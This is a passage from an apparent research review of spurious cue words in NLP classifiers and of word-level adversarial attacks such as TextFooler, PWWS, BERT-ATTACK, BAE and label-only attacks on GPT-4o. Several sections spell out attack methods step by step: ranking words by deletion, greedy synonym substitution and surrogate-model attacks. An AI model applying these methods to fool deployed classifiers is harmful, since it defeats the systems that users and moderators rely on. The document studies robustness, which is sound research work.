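The results Du and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that models "concentrate mainly on information on the head of the distribution". The most important word lies outside the head in three examples out of four on MNLI, and in nine out of ten on FEVER. They also don't compare these results with chance. The head is 5% of the vocabulary but a much larger share of running text, because function words and punctuation are common. If half the words in a typical example belonged to the head, picking words at random would put at least one of the top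 three there 88% of the time. It would put the top word there 50% of the time, which is more often than BERT's top word falls in the head on either dataset.

Du and colleagues also found that the top-scored word was in the hypothesis in 75.8% of entailment examples, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral ones. This agrees with the hypothesis-only tests, but it is hard to interpret because of how they calculated the scores. They put a second network on top of BERT and measured gradients only from BERT's output onwards, after BERT had mixed information from the whole input into the numbers for each word. A high score at "not" could therefore partly reflect information from the premise. The model also got 84.2% on MNLI, far above the 55.5% of Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model, so it can't have been ignoring the premise. The scores also show the size of a word's effect but not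 its direction, so a top-scored word may have counted against the prediction.

Du and colleagues also combined the attribution scores with a measure of how early the model learned each example, and used the result to train the model to be less confident on examples with strong cues. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.0% on HANS, a test set where relying on shared words leads to mistakes. When they randomly shuffled the cue measurements among the training examples, accuracy still rose to 55.3%, so about half of the gain apparently did not come from identifying the right examples. On the hard part of another test set, MNLI, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.7% with the shuffled measurements and rose to 77.1% with the unshuffled ones. The measurements seem to contain some real information about cues, though less than the HANS result alone would suggest.

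### Why attention weights are weaker evidence

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution score, but researchers dispute whether they explain a prediction. The case against them is visible in the calculation itself. An attention head (one of many units in each layer that combine information from different words) produces a weighted sum:

output = Σᵢ (weight of word i) × (content of word i)

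Suppose "the" gets an attention weight of 0.9 and "awful" gets 0.1, but the content of "the" would move the negative score by only 0.01 and that of "awful" by 2. Their contributions are then 0.009 and 0.2, so "awful" has over 20 times the effect of "the" with a ninth of the attention.

Attention weights are also the same whether you ask why the model gave "negative" a high probability or why it gave "positive" a low one, whereas integrated gradients explains the probability of a particular label. Beyond the first layer, a weight on the position of "awful" is a weight on a mixture of "awful" and the words around it. The scores calculated by Du and colleagues have this problem too, since they start from BERT's output. Attention weights still provide some information, because a head takes nothing from a position to which it gives zero weight. A high weight is a reason to test a word, but it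 doesn't establish that the word influenced the answer.

You can check any of these methods by planting a cue, so that you know the right answer in advance. Du and colleagues put an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples in MNLI, then trained a compact version of BERT on the altered data. When they put the mark in front of every hypothesis in a test set, the model answered "entailment" every time. A sound attribution method should give that mark the top score. Joshi and colleagues planted a subtler cue by adding two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were neutral. A method that fails on a planted cue is not worth trusting on natural ones, but passing is weaker evidence that the method works, because natural cues such as "for" and "to" are faint, numerous and hard to separate from meaning.

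### Tests where the cue gives the wrong answer

The most direct approach is to change the text and see how the model's prediction responds. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, such as an actor's name in a film review, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks that the prediction reverses. BERT failed a sensitivity test of this kind, Niven and Kao's mirrored questions.

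Neither test works well for negation in NLI. Deleting "not" from a contradicting hypothesis usually changes the correct label, so a changed prediction doesn't indicate a fault. One way to test whether the model answers "contradiction" because of "not" alone is to write new examples that contain "not" but aren't contradictions.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models rely on word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", although it contains every word of both. Training on MNLI does little to teach a model the difference, because 2,158 of its examples support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. The paper's test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates,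 and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them.

On HANS, BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, got nearly everything right when the answer was entailment, but mostly scored under 10% when it wasn't. BERT got 0% on non-entailment pairs that swap subject and object, like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, with almost the same accuracy for both answers, and trained linguists got 97%. People therefore find HANS fairly difficult, but they don't share the models' tendency to answer entailment when it's wrong.

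McCoy and colleagues think BERT's poor results on HANS were mostly due to its training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. But when they left entailed passive sentences out of the added data and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got 0% on entailed passives, apparently because it had replaced one crude rule with another.

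HANS may overstate how much models rely on word overlap. Joshi and colleagues picked out the MNLI examples in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise but the answer is not entailment. BERT got 82.5% of these right, but only 12.9% of the comparable examples in HANS. The larger version of RoBERTa got 93.6% and 56.2%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences beginning with "Probably". BERT may therefore rely on overlap mainly when it can't parse the grammar, which is still a real fault but a narrower one than relying on overlap in general.

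Word overlap is a relation between two sentences rather than a cue word, so a model can depend on it regardless of which words the sentences share. It could still matter for synonym attacks, because replacing a word in the hypothesis with a synonym usually reduces the overlap.

### Removing a cue and keeping the label

UNMASK, a system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, tests for invariance by rewriting text to remove a cue while keeping the correct label.

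The system also found the cues itself. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposed patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For MNLI it proposed 625. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the system kept the ten that best combined a strong association with a label, wide coverage and precision. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern, and the code confirmed that the pattern was gone. A different language model labelled each rewritten pair without being shown the intended answer, and the system discarded the pair if the label had changed. A pattern counted as used by the classifier if removing it lowered the label's probability by at least 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

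| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Pairs tested | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
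| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
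| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

(In the last three rows, "then" separates words in the premise from words in the hypothesis.)

Ravuru and Srivastava use the bottom row to show that a model need not use a strongly correlated pattern, but the row is weak evidence for that. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words did. The result was not statistically significant because it rested on 27 pairs instead of 421. By the paper's estimate, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it is still unknown whether BERT uses this pattern. There is better evidence that RoBERTa doesn't use the patterns in the three rows above, since the effects were close to zero on somewhat larger samples.

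Four of the six patterns that RoBERTa used involve overlap and length rather than words, so the evidence for cue words in the strict sense is limited to negation and a few absolute words. The negation test covers particular words more than negation in general. (The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but its tables give it for a list of 21 negation words.) In the published example of a rewrite, a hypothesis about temples in Nepal loses "neither" and "no one" but gains "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepts this because "cannot" isn't on its list. The change would hardly affect a model that responds to negation in general, so the true reliance on negation may be larger than 7.9 points.

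Other problems push the estimates up. When an example contains several patterns, GPT-4o removes them together, as it did with four in the Nepal rewrite, so the estimate for each pattern includes the effects of the others. Removing overlap means paraphrasing most of a sentence, which can make entailment harder to recognise even if the model doesn't rely on overlap. Comparing these rewrites with equally heavy ones that keep the overlap would show how much of the effect comes from the overlap itself. Label errors seem to be a smaller problem, since a human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept their label.

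### The odd case of sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2. The patterns were lists of words such as "stupid" and "crap", or "superb" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of the 20 patterns occurred often enough to test, and by the test's criterion the model used none of them. Removing them lowered the label's probability by an average of 0.7 percentage points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2. These results come from one training run of one model, BERT.

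BERT may still depend on sentiment words despite this result. The rewrite has to stay as negative as the original, so it must express the same dislike in other words. IMDB reviews also average 231 words, and a review that calls a film stupid probably criticises it in several other ways. As with "wonderful" and "superb", if either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, even though the model depends on both. The paper interprets the result in two incompatible ways. The main text says that sentiment words are what the task measures, which seems right, but an appendix describes them as correlations that the model has "learned to ignore".

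The result was the opposite on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where both models counted as using all ten patterns. Some patterns were plainly spurious cues, such as mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, and removing these lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are clearly relevant to the task. So a task-relevant word can have almost no effect in one dataset and a very large one in another, perhaps because a single insult is often enough to make a comment toxic. UNMASK measures whether a prediction depends on a pattern once the label is held fixed, not whether the pattern is spurious.

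### Does removing the dependence help?

If models really depend on the patterns UNMASK found, training against those patterns should make the models more reliable. The best method for NLI trained BERT alongside a small model that saw only the patterns, and scored their combined prediction, so BERT gained little from learning what the small model could already predict. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. On the examples where overlap alone gives the wrong answer, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, though the runs varied by almost 19 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

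On CivilComments, the relevant measure is accuracy on the lowest-scoring of 16 groups, each made up of toxic or non-toxic comments about one identity. Retraining only BERT's final layer, on data balanced using UNMASK's patterns, raised this from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Six of UNMASK's ten patterns matched identities from the hand-made list, which UNMASK had not been given.

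The elaborate search and testing may not have been necessary. With a slightly simpler version of the NLI method, BERT reached 63.8% on HANS using UNMASK's patterns and 60.5% using a plain list of ten high-PMI words. The difference could be chance, since the first figure varied by about four points between runs and the second comes from a single run. On CivilComments, leaving out the one pattern that failed a stricter version of the test improved the worst group's score by 1.2 points, which is also within the noise.

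Retraining only BERT's final layer on the NLI patterns reduced the measured dependence on them by 62%, but it barely improved the model's HANS score and lowered its MNLI score by 3.4 points. A model can therefore become less sensitive to the listed patterns without getting better at the examples where those patterns mislead.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with better and worse answers, used to test reward models (which score a chatbot's answers during its training). In the safety section, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being the better answer. In the maths section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7. In the section on staying focused, answers of more than 300 words tended to be worse. They did not test a reward model, so these are only correlations in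 the data. Some are surely legitimate, since refusing to hand over personal information is often the right answer.

### Erasing a cue inside the model

Rewriting a text always changes more than the cue. Researchers can avoid this by editing the model's internal representations instead of the text. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this with LEACE, a method that finds and removes the directions in those representations that indicate whether a pattern is present.

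BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI, while RoBERTa lost only two points on SNLI. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that erasing features such as negation from a model's internal representation significantly hurts its performance. But erasing "not" removes the model's legitimate use of the word as well as its use as a crude cue.

The same operation on film reviews casts more doubt on the finding that BERT makes no use of sentiment words. Rewriting reviews without these words hardly changed BERT's predictions, but erasing the corresponding directions cut its accuracy on IMDB from 92.1% to 72.2%. This suggests that BERT depends on something that "stupid", "crap" and "terrible" have in common, which would remain when a rewrite replaces one of them with a different complaint. It doesn't show that BERT depends on any one of these words, since they probably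 share the erased directions with every other expression of dislike.

LEACE also can't show which parts of the model carry a cue's influence to the prediction. To find out, researchers would have to change one component at a time, for example by replacing one attention head's output with its output for a text without the cue. If the prediction changed, that head would be carrying the cue's influence. Researchers could then check whether the head responded to "not" in every sentence or only where the negation mattered.

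## How does a word-level attack choose and replace words?

Without access to a model's internals, a black-box attacker can still delete a word from a text and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, scores every word this way and sets aside common function words. It then replaces the remaining words with near-synonyms, starting with the highest-scoring, until the label changes. It doesn't use the training data, so it can't distinguish spurious cues from task-relevant words.

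### Scoring words by deletion

Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to its original answer, Y, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the classifier still answers Y after the deletion, the importance score is the fall in that probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the answer to another label, Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

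I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With two labels, the second bracket always equals the first, so the score doubles when the label flips. This doesn't affect the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label must push the original label's probability below 0.5, which is already a larger drop than any deletion that leaves the label unchanged. With three labels, the extra term can change the ranking. Suppose an NLI model gives contradiction 0.60, neutral 0.30 and entailment 0.10. Deleting one word changes these to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and deleting another changes them to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08. The first deletion lowers the probability of contradiction more (by 0.24, against 0.18), but the second flips the label to neutral. The 0.20 rise in neutral is therefore added to the second word's score, which becomes 0.38 and ranks higher.

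Take the invented review "The acting is dreadful and the plot drags", and suppose a classifier gives it a 0.90 probability of being negative.

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" afterwards | Importance score | Stop word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.40 | 1.00 | No |
| drags | 0.72 | 0.18 | No |
| is | 0.82 | 0.08 | Yes |
| plot | 0.84 | 0.06 | No |
| acting | 0.87 | 0.03 | No |
| and | 0.89 | 0.01 | Yes |
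| the (either one) | 0.90 | 0.00 | Yes |

Stop words are common function words that a program ignores. After the scoring, TextFooler removes them from the list of words to replace, because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. In the example, this removes "is", which has the third-highest score, and leaves "dreadful", "drags", "plot" and "acting", in that order.

Like any deletion test, the score misses the importance of words that support the same label, such as "wonderful" and "superb" in the same review. TextFooler also calculates the scores only once, so they don't change when replacing one word makes another more important. And deletion often leaves an ungrammatical sentence ("The acting is and the plot drags"), so part of a score may reflect how the classifier handles bad grammar.

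### Finding a substitute

For each word on the list, TextFooler does the following:

1. It finds up to 50 candidate synonyms by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Jin and colleagues used vectors designed for finding synonyms, and required a cosine similarity above 0.7 (identical directions score 1).
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
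3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that change the meaning too much, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns whole sentences into vectors.
4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text and stops.
5. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the original label most, provided that one does, and goes on to the next word.

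This is a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time and never goes back. If it reaches the end of the list without changing the label, the attack fails.

In the invented review, suppose the candidates for "dreadful" are "awful", "terrible", "frightful", "scary" and "dreadfully". The part-of-speech check removes "dreadfully", and the sentence check removes "scary". The probability of "negative" is 0.93 with "awful", 0.91 with "terrible" and 0.74 with "frightful". None of these flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "frightful" and moves on to "drags". "Hauls" lowers the probability to 0.42 and "pulls" to 0.46. Both flip the label, and if the version with "pulls" is closer to the original, the result is "The acting is frightful and the plot pulls". The classifier labels this positive, with two of the eight words changed.

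Suppose also that replacing "drags" with "pulls", with "dreadful" still in place, would have cut the probability from 0.90 to 0.65. This fall of 0.25 is larger than the 0.18 caused by deleting "drags", so "pulls" must itself push the classifier towards "positive", perhaps because reviewers write that a film pulls them in. An importance score measures the influence of the word that the attack removes, not that of the word it inserts.

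TextFooler's released code differs from its published description. According to TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, the code accepts synonyms with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, rather than the published 0.7. The part-of-speech check also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. One of TextFooler's developers said on GitHub that they had no time to design a finer rule. This looser check would allow one mistake that Jin and colleagues report, in which "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

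A bug made the sentence check much stricter than intended. The code should have turned the angle between two sentence vectors into a score of 1 − angle/π, but it left out the division by π. With a threshold of 0.5, the correct formula would accept angles of up to 90 degrees, while the faulty one accepts at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. However, the check compares each new version with the current, partly altered text, so several small changes can add up to a large one.

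TextAttack's version skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words. SNLI hypotheses average eight words, so most would be exempt. This is consistent with an experiment by Jin and colleagues. When they removed the check, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI, but from 11.5% to 6.2% on the film reviews in the MR dataset. They attribute this to the encoder being insensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences.

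### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT models on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The fourth column below is approximate because it is the average share of words changed times the average text length.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Words changed | Roughly how many words | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 | 166 |
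| IMDB (full film reviews) | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 | 827 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 | 357 |
| Fake News (real or fake articles) | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% | 104 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% → 4.0% | 18.5% | 1 or 2 | 60 |
| MNLI (matched test set) | 85.1% → 9.6% | 15.2% | 2 | 78 |

The attack changes a few words per text on MR and the NLI datasets, but it replaced about a hundred words per article on Fake News. Jin and colleagues also found it easy to make Fake News classifiers label a real article as fake, and much harder to make them label a fake article as real.

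Two native speakers judged 100 altered texts from MR and 100 from SNLI. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. Their average ratings for similarity in meaning, from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar), were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar scores, out of 5, fell from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. The MR ratings are for texts that fooled the older WordLSTM model, which was easier to attack than BERT, so they may overstate the quality of the texts that fooled BERT.

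Replacing a word is especially likely to change the correct label in natural language inference (NLI). Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise that says a kid is running. This entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so a model that changes its answer from entailment to neutral when "kid" is replaced with "girl" is right.

In tests of TextFooler on IMDB, texts altered to fool one model mostly didn't fool another. BERT still classified 87.9% of the texts that had fooled the WordLSTM correctly, and the WordLSTM got 85.1% right on texts that had fooled BERT. The attacks transferred better on SNLI, where accuracy fell to between 49% and 68%, depending on the pair of models. Models trained on the same reviews could learn the same cue words, so if the IMDB attacks worked mainly by removing cues that every model had learned, more of them should have fooled the other model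 too. But TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its texts probably only just fool the model they were written for, and a slightly different model could get them right even if it used the same cues.

### Ranked words against random words

To see how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues selected the words to change at random instead. They kept the share of words changed and the method for choosing substitutes the same.

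| | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's original accuracy | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| After changing random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| After changing the highest-ranked words | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

On AG News, changing random words lowers BERT's accuracy by 13 points, while changing the words ranked highest by deletion lowers it by 82. BERT's predictions must therefore depend on some words far more than on others, and deletion is a good way to find those words.

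High-importance words are not necessarily spurious cues. A person judging "The acting is dreadful and the plot drags" also relies on "dreadful" and "drags", so any competent sentiment classifier should give those words high importance scores. Random replacement should do little harm to a good classifier because most of the words it replaces have little bearing on the label. TextFooler's results are troubling because replacing words with near-synonyms changes the classifier's answer. The ablation (the comparison with one step removed) can't explain this because it used the same method for finding synonyms in both conditions.

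### The appeal to Niven and Kao

Jin and colleagues introduce the ranking step by observing that only some keywords strongly influence a prediction. They say this echoes Niven and Kao's discovery that "BERT attends to the statistical cues of some words".

The cues that Niven and Kao identified make this an odd precedent. "Not", "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot" are all made up of function words, the kind that TextFooler's stop-word filter excludes from replacement. The stop-word list in TextFooler's released code, which TextAttack reproduces, includes "not", "is", "are" and "cannot". It omits "do" and "will", though it includes "don't" and "won't". TextFooler could therefore replace "do" if it found an acceptable synonym, but it can never replace "not", the cue for which Niven and Kao had the most evidence.

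The list also stops TextFooler from replacing many of the cue words that other researchers found in SNLI, including "nobody", "no", "never", "for", "to" and "there". But TextFooler can still replace content words such as "sleeping" and "outdoors", which also predict SNLI labels. The filter therefore undermines the citation but doesn't rule out cue words as an explanation of the attack.

A protected cue word could also help an attacker by remaining in the sentence. Suppose an NLI model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, but other words in the hypothesis outweigh it and the model correctly answers "entailment". If an attack replaces those other words with ones that carry less weight, the effect of "not" can change the answer to "contradiction". Jin and colleagues didn't test for this, which would require removing the model's reliance on "not" and then repeating the attack.

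The models TextFooler attacked also had far more training data (from about 9,000 examples for MR to 570,000 for SNLI) than Niven and Kao's BERT, so they may have relied less on crude cues.

### Other ways to rank and replace words

Attacks published around the same time keep the two steps but carry them out differently. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) lists several ways to rank words in a greedy attack, with random order as the control. An attacker can score each word by the effect of deleting it or of replacing it with a token that stands for an unknown word. A third method combines the unknown-token score with the damage that the best available substitute would do.

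The combined score comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, whose attack is known as PWWS. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related words, and finds the best substitute for every word before deciding on an order. The priority of word i is

H(i) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where Sᵢ is the fall in the correct label's probability when the unknown token replaces the word, and ΔPᵢ is the fall when the best substitute does. The softmax turns the S values into positive weights that sum to 1, each proportional to e to the power Sᵢ. In the invented review, suppose the unknown token has the same effect as deletion, so S is 0.50 for "dreadful" and 0.18 for "drags". The weight of "dreadful" is then only about 1.4 times that of "drags". The best substitutes lower the probability by 0.16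 and 0.25, so PWWS would replace "drags" first, whereas TextFooler starts with "dreadful". PWWS is mostly ranking words by how much damage their substitutes do.

PWWS also has an unusual way of replacing names. It uses labelled data to find the most frequent name of the same type that never appears in texts with the original text's label. If a positive review mentions Spielberg, the new name might be that of a director who appears only in negative reviews. PWWS therefore deliberately inserts a cue word, chosen because it correlates with the wrong label. However, Ren and colleagues' main results don't separate the effect of changing names from the effect of ordinary synonyms.

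Ren and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the order of replacement matters less than TextFooler's ablation implies. One version of their attack went through the review from left to right, replacing each word with its most damaging synonym. On IMDB, it cut an LSTM network's accuracy from 84.9% to 3.6%. Ordering the words by S alone cut it to 3.9%, and ordering them by PWWS's combined score cut it to 2.0%. On a second network, the left-to-right version still cut accuracy to 10.0%, but it changed 15.1% of the words, compared with 3.8% for PWWS. These attacks could keep replacing words until the label changed, whereas TextFooler's random version had a fixed allowance of words. A good ranking seems mainly to let an attacker succeed with fewer changes. The comparisons didn't include BERT, however.

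*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one BERT to attack another. The attack replaces each word with BERT's mask token and ranks the words by how far the score for the correct label drops. To find replacements, it gives the unmasked text to a pre-trained BERT and takes the words BERT predicts as most likely at that position, so the candidates fit the context. Likely words aren't always synonyms ("good" and "bad" fit the same sentences), so the attack filters out antonyms for sentiment tasks. On IMDB it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, both slightly better than TextFooler's results, and it needed 454 queries per text compared with TextFooler's 1,134. On SNLI hypotheses it was weaker than TextFooler, leaving accuracy at 7.4%.

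Li and colleagues conclude from the small number of changes that BERT judges long reviews by only a few words, which they say people don't do. They didn't measure how many words people rely on. They also tested the ranking on MNLI, where BERT started at 85.1% accuracy. Replacing the most important words first reduced accuracy to 7.9% with 8.8% of words changed. Random order reduced it to 20.2% with 12.2% changed, and replacing the least important words first reduced it to 27.2% with 15.0% changed. This complicates their claim, because replacing the least important words first should have had almost no effect if predictions depended only on the few words with high scores. Some of these replacements probably changed the meaning, since human judges labelled 90% of the original MNLI pairs correctly but only 70% of the altered ones.

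Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, ranked words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and then had BERT fill in a blank. The blank either takes the place of an important word or goes beside it as an insertion. From BERT's 50 likeliest words, the attack keeps those that pass a sentence-similarity check, and replacements must also match the original part of speech. Three annotators judged reviews altered to fool BERT, from three datasets. They identified the original sentiment in 84% to 85% of the texts with BAE's replacements and 79% to 83% of those with TextFooler's, compared with 90% to 96% of unaltered texts. As an attack on BERT, replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler. It left accuracy on MR at 44.1%, against 30.7% for TextFooler. (TextFooler did worse here than in the original study, probably because of stricter limits: its altered reviews had an average similarity of 0.90 to the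 originals, up from 0.65.)

BAE's insertions are more informative about cue words because they leave every original word in place. Insertions alone reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.3% to 32.1%, nearly as far as TextFooler did by replacing words, so an attack can evidently succeed without removing any cue. In one example, BERT classified "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive, but "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" as negative. The insertions include "lovely" and "pleasant", which should both be cues for praise. A classifier that merely added up sentiment words would have become more confident that the review was positive. Either BERT learned some unexpected association with one of the new words, or the odd phrasing disrupted how it processed the sentence.

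### When the attacker sees only labels

All these attacks need the classifier's confidence, which many commercial systems don't reveal. If the attacker sees only the label, deleting a word usually produces no visible change, so the attacker can't rank the words by their effect. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by using data from their own earlier successes or by testing changes on a substitute model first.

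Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, start by replacing random words with synonyms until the label flips, then restore as many originals as they can. After that, the attack repeatedly swaps one of the changed words for another synonym. It counts how often changing each position has gone with a flipped label, and gives position j the weight

A(j) = exp(f(j)) / Σₜ exp(f(t))

where f(j) is the count. Three extra flips multiply a position's weight by about 20. The attack combines this weight with measures of similarity and fluency to decide which new versions are worth a query. With the weights, 28.8% of the versions it submitted flipped the label, compared with 21.8% when it used only similarity and fluency.

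With 50 queries per text, LBA fooled BERT on 90.7% of the MR reviews, while TextFooler fooled it on 13.7% despite having access to the confidence scores. Part of the gap arises because TextFooler spends many of its queries on deletions, and with 150 queries it reached 73.2%. LBA's ranking doesn't explain its success rate, since the four older label-only attacks in the comparison began with the same random replacements and had the same success rate. But LBA changed only 14% of the words, compared with between 22% and 31% for the other four. Random replacement can thus flip most predictions if the attacker may change enough words, though the changes may alter the text's meaning. When LBA used 100 queries per text, human judges gave its altered MR reviews their original label only 70.4% of the time.

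The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes even fewer queries. It gets the target model's labels for 50 texts, groups the texts into three clusters by content and label, and trains a small surrogate model to predict the cluster. To attack a text, it finds the cluster furthest from the text in meaning. It then deletes words one at a time and ranks them by how much each deletion raises the surrogate's probability for that cluster. In the paper's example, "Mike hate this awful food", "hate" and "awful" rank highest. The attack replaces words in this order until the surrogate's prediction changes or the text becomes too different from the original, and only then sends the result to the target model.

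On texts labelled with one of six emotions, a single query per text changed the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 45.5% of cases on average, and the best of five attempts did so in 69.4%. On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, the figures were 41.4% and 69.4%. Some of these changes may be slight, since a move from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success. But the attack ranks words using only the surrogate, a small model trained on 50 texts, so to succeed this often, the words that influence the surrogate must often influence GPT-4o too. This overlap doesn't require a shared spurious cue, because words like "hate" and "awful" would influence any model that understood the sentence.

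## Why would a word's correlation with a label help an attacker?

Replacing a word with a synonym can change a prediction because the old word may have supported the correct label or the new word may support a wrong one. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) gives a statistical reason to expect the second effect. In a finite dataset with a large vocabulary, some neutral words will appear more often under one label than the other by chance. If a classifier learns these chance correlations, an attacker can swap neutral words for synonyms that favour the wrong label.

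### "Certainly" and "definitely"

Their example is a set of reviews in which "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews, while its synonym "certainly" doesn't. The consequences are easiest to see in Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. With two labels, the weight is

weight(word) = ln [ word's share of all words in positive reviews / its share in negative reviews ]

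Take an invented training set with 100,000 words of positive reviews and 100,000 words of negative ones.

| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| certainly | 10 | 10 | ln(10/10) = 0 |
| definitely | 14 | 6 | ln(14/6) = 0.85 |

Suppose a mildly critical review contains "certainly", and its words' weights add up to −0.60. If the two labels are equally common, this sum is the log-odds that the review is positive, so the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^0.60), or 0.35. Replacing "certainly" with "definitely" raises the sum to 0.25 and the probability to 0.56. The predicted label flips, although the review means the same as before. This can happen because Naive Bayes learns each word's weight separately, so it can give synonyms different weights.

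A word can correlate with a label by chance, even when the data is collected without mistakes. If a neutral word occurs 20 times, the chance that at least 14 of those occurrences are in positive reviews is 5.8%. Among 1,000 such words, about 58 would lean this far towards "positive", and another 58 towards "negative".

### How many words lean by chance?

Kuleshov and colleagues call a neutral word spurious if its weight towards the attacker's chosen label exceeds a threshold γ. Such a word is one kind of spurious cue, produced by sampling luck rather than by the habits of crowd workers. Their first proposition concerns V neutral words, each with a probability of occurring of at most p, in a dataset of size D:

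expected number of spurious words ≥ V × [1 − Φ(γ/σ)], where σ² = (1/D) × (1/p − 1)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ measures how far chance typically moves a neutral word's weight from zero. With D = 10,000 and p = 0.001, σ² is 999/10,000, so σ is 0.316. A threshold of 0.5, meaning the word is about 1.65 times as frequent under one label as under the other, is then 1.58 standard deviations from zero. A normal variable exceeds that 5.7% of the time, so out of 10,000 neutral words, at least about 570 should have weights above the threshold for the label the attacker wants.

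The true number is probably much higher than 570. The proof splits the data equally between the two labels, which makes the variance four times the value in the formula. The larger variance gives about 2,100 words. An exact count supports the higher figure, since a word that occurs ten times needs a split of at least 7 to 3 to pass the threshold, and the chance of that is 17%.

Rarer words are more likely to correlate with a label. The table varies only p and holds D, V and the threshold fixed.

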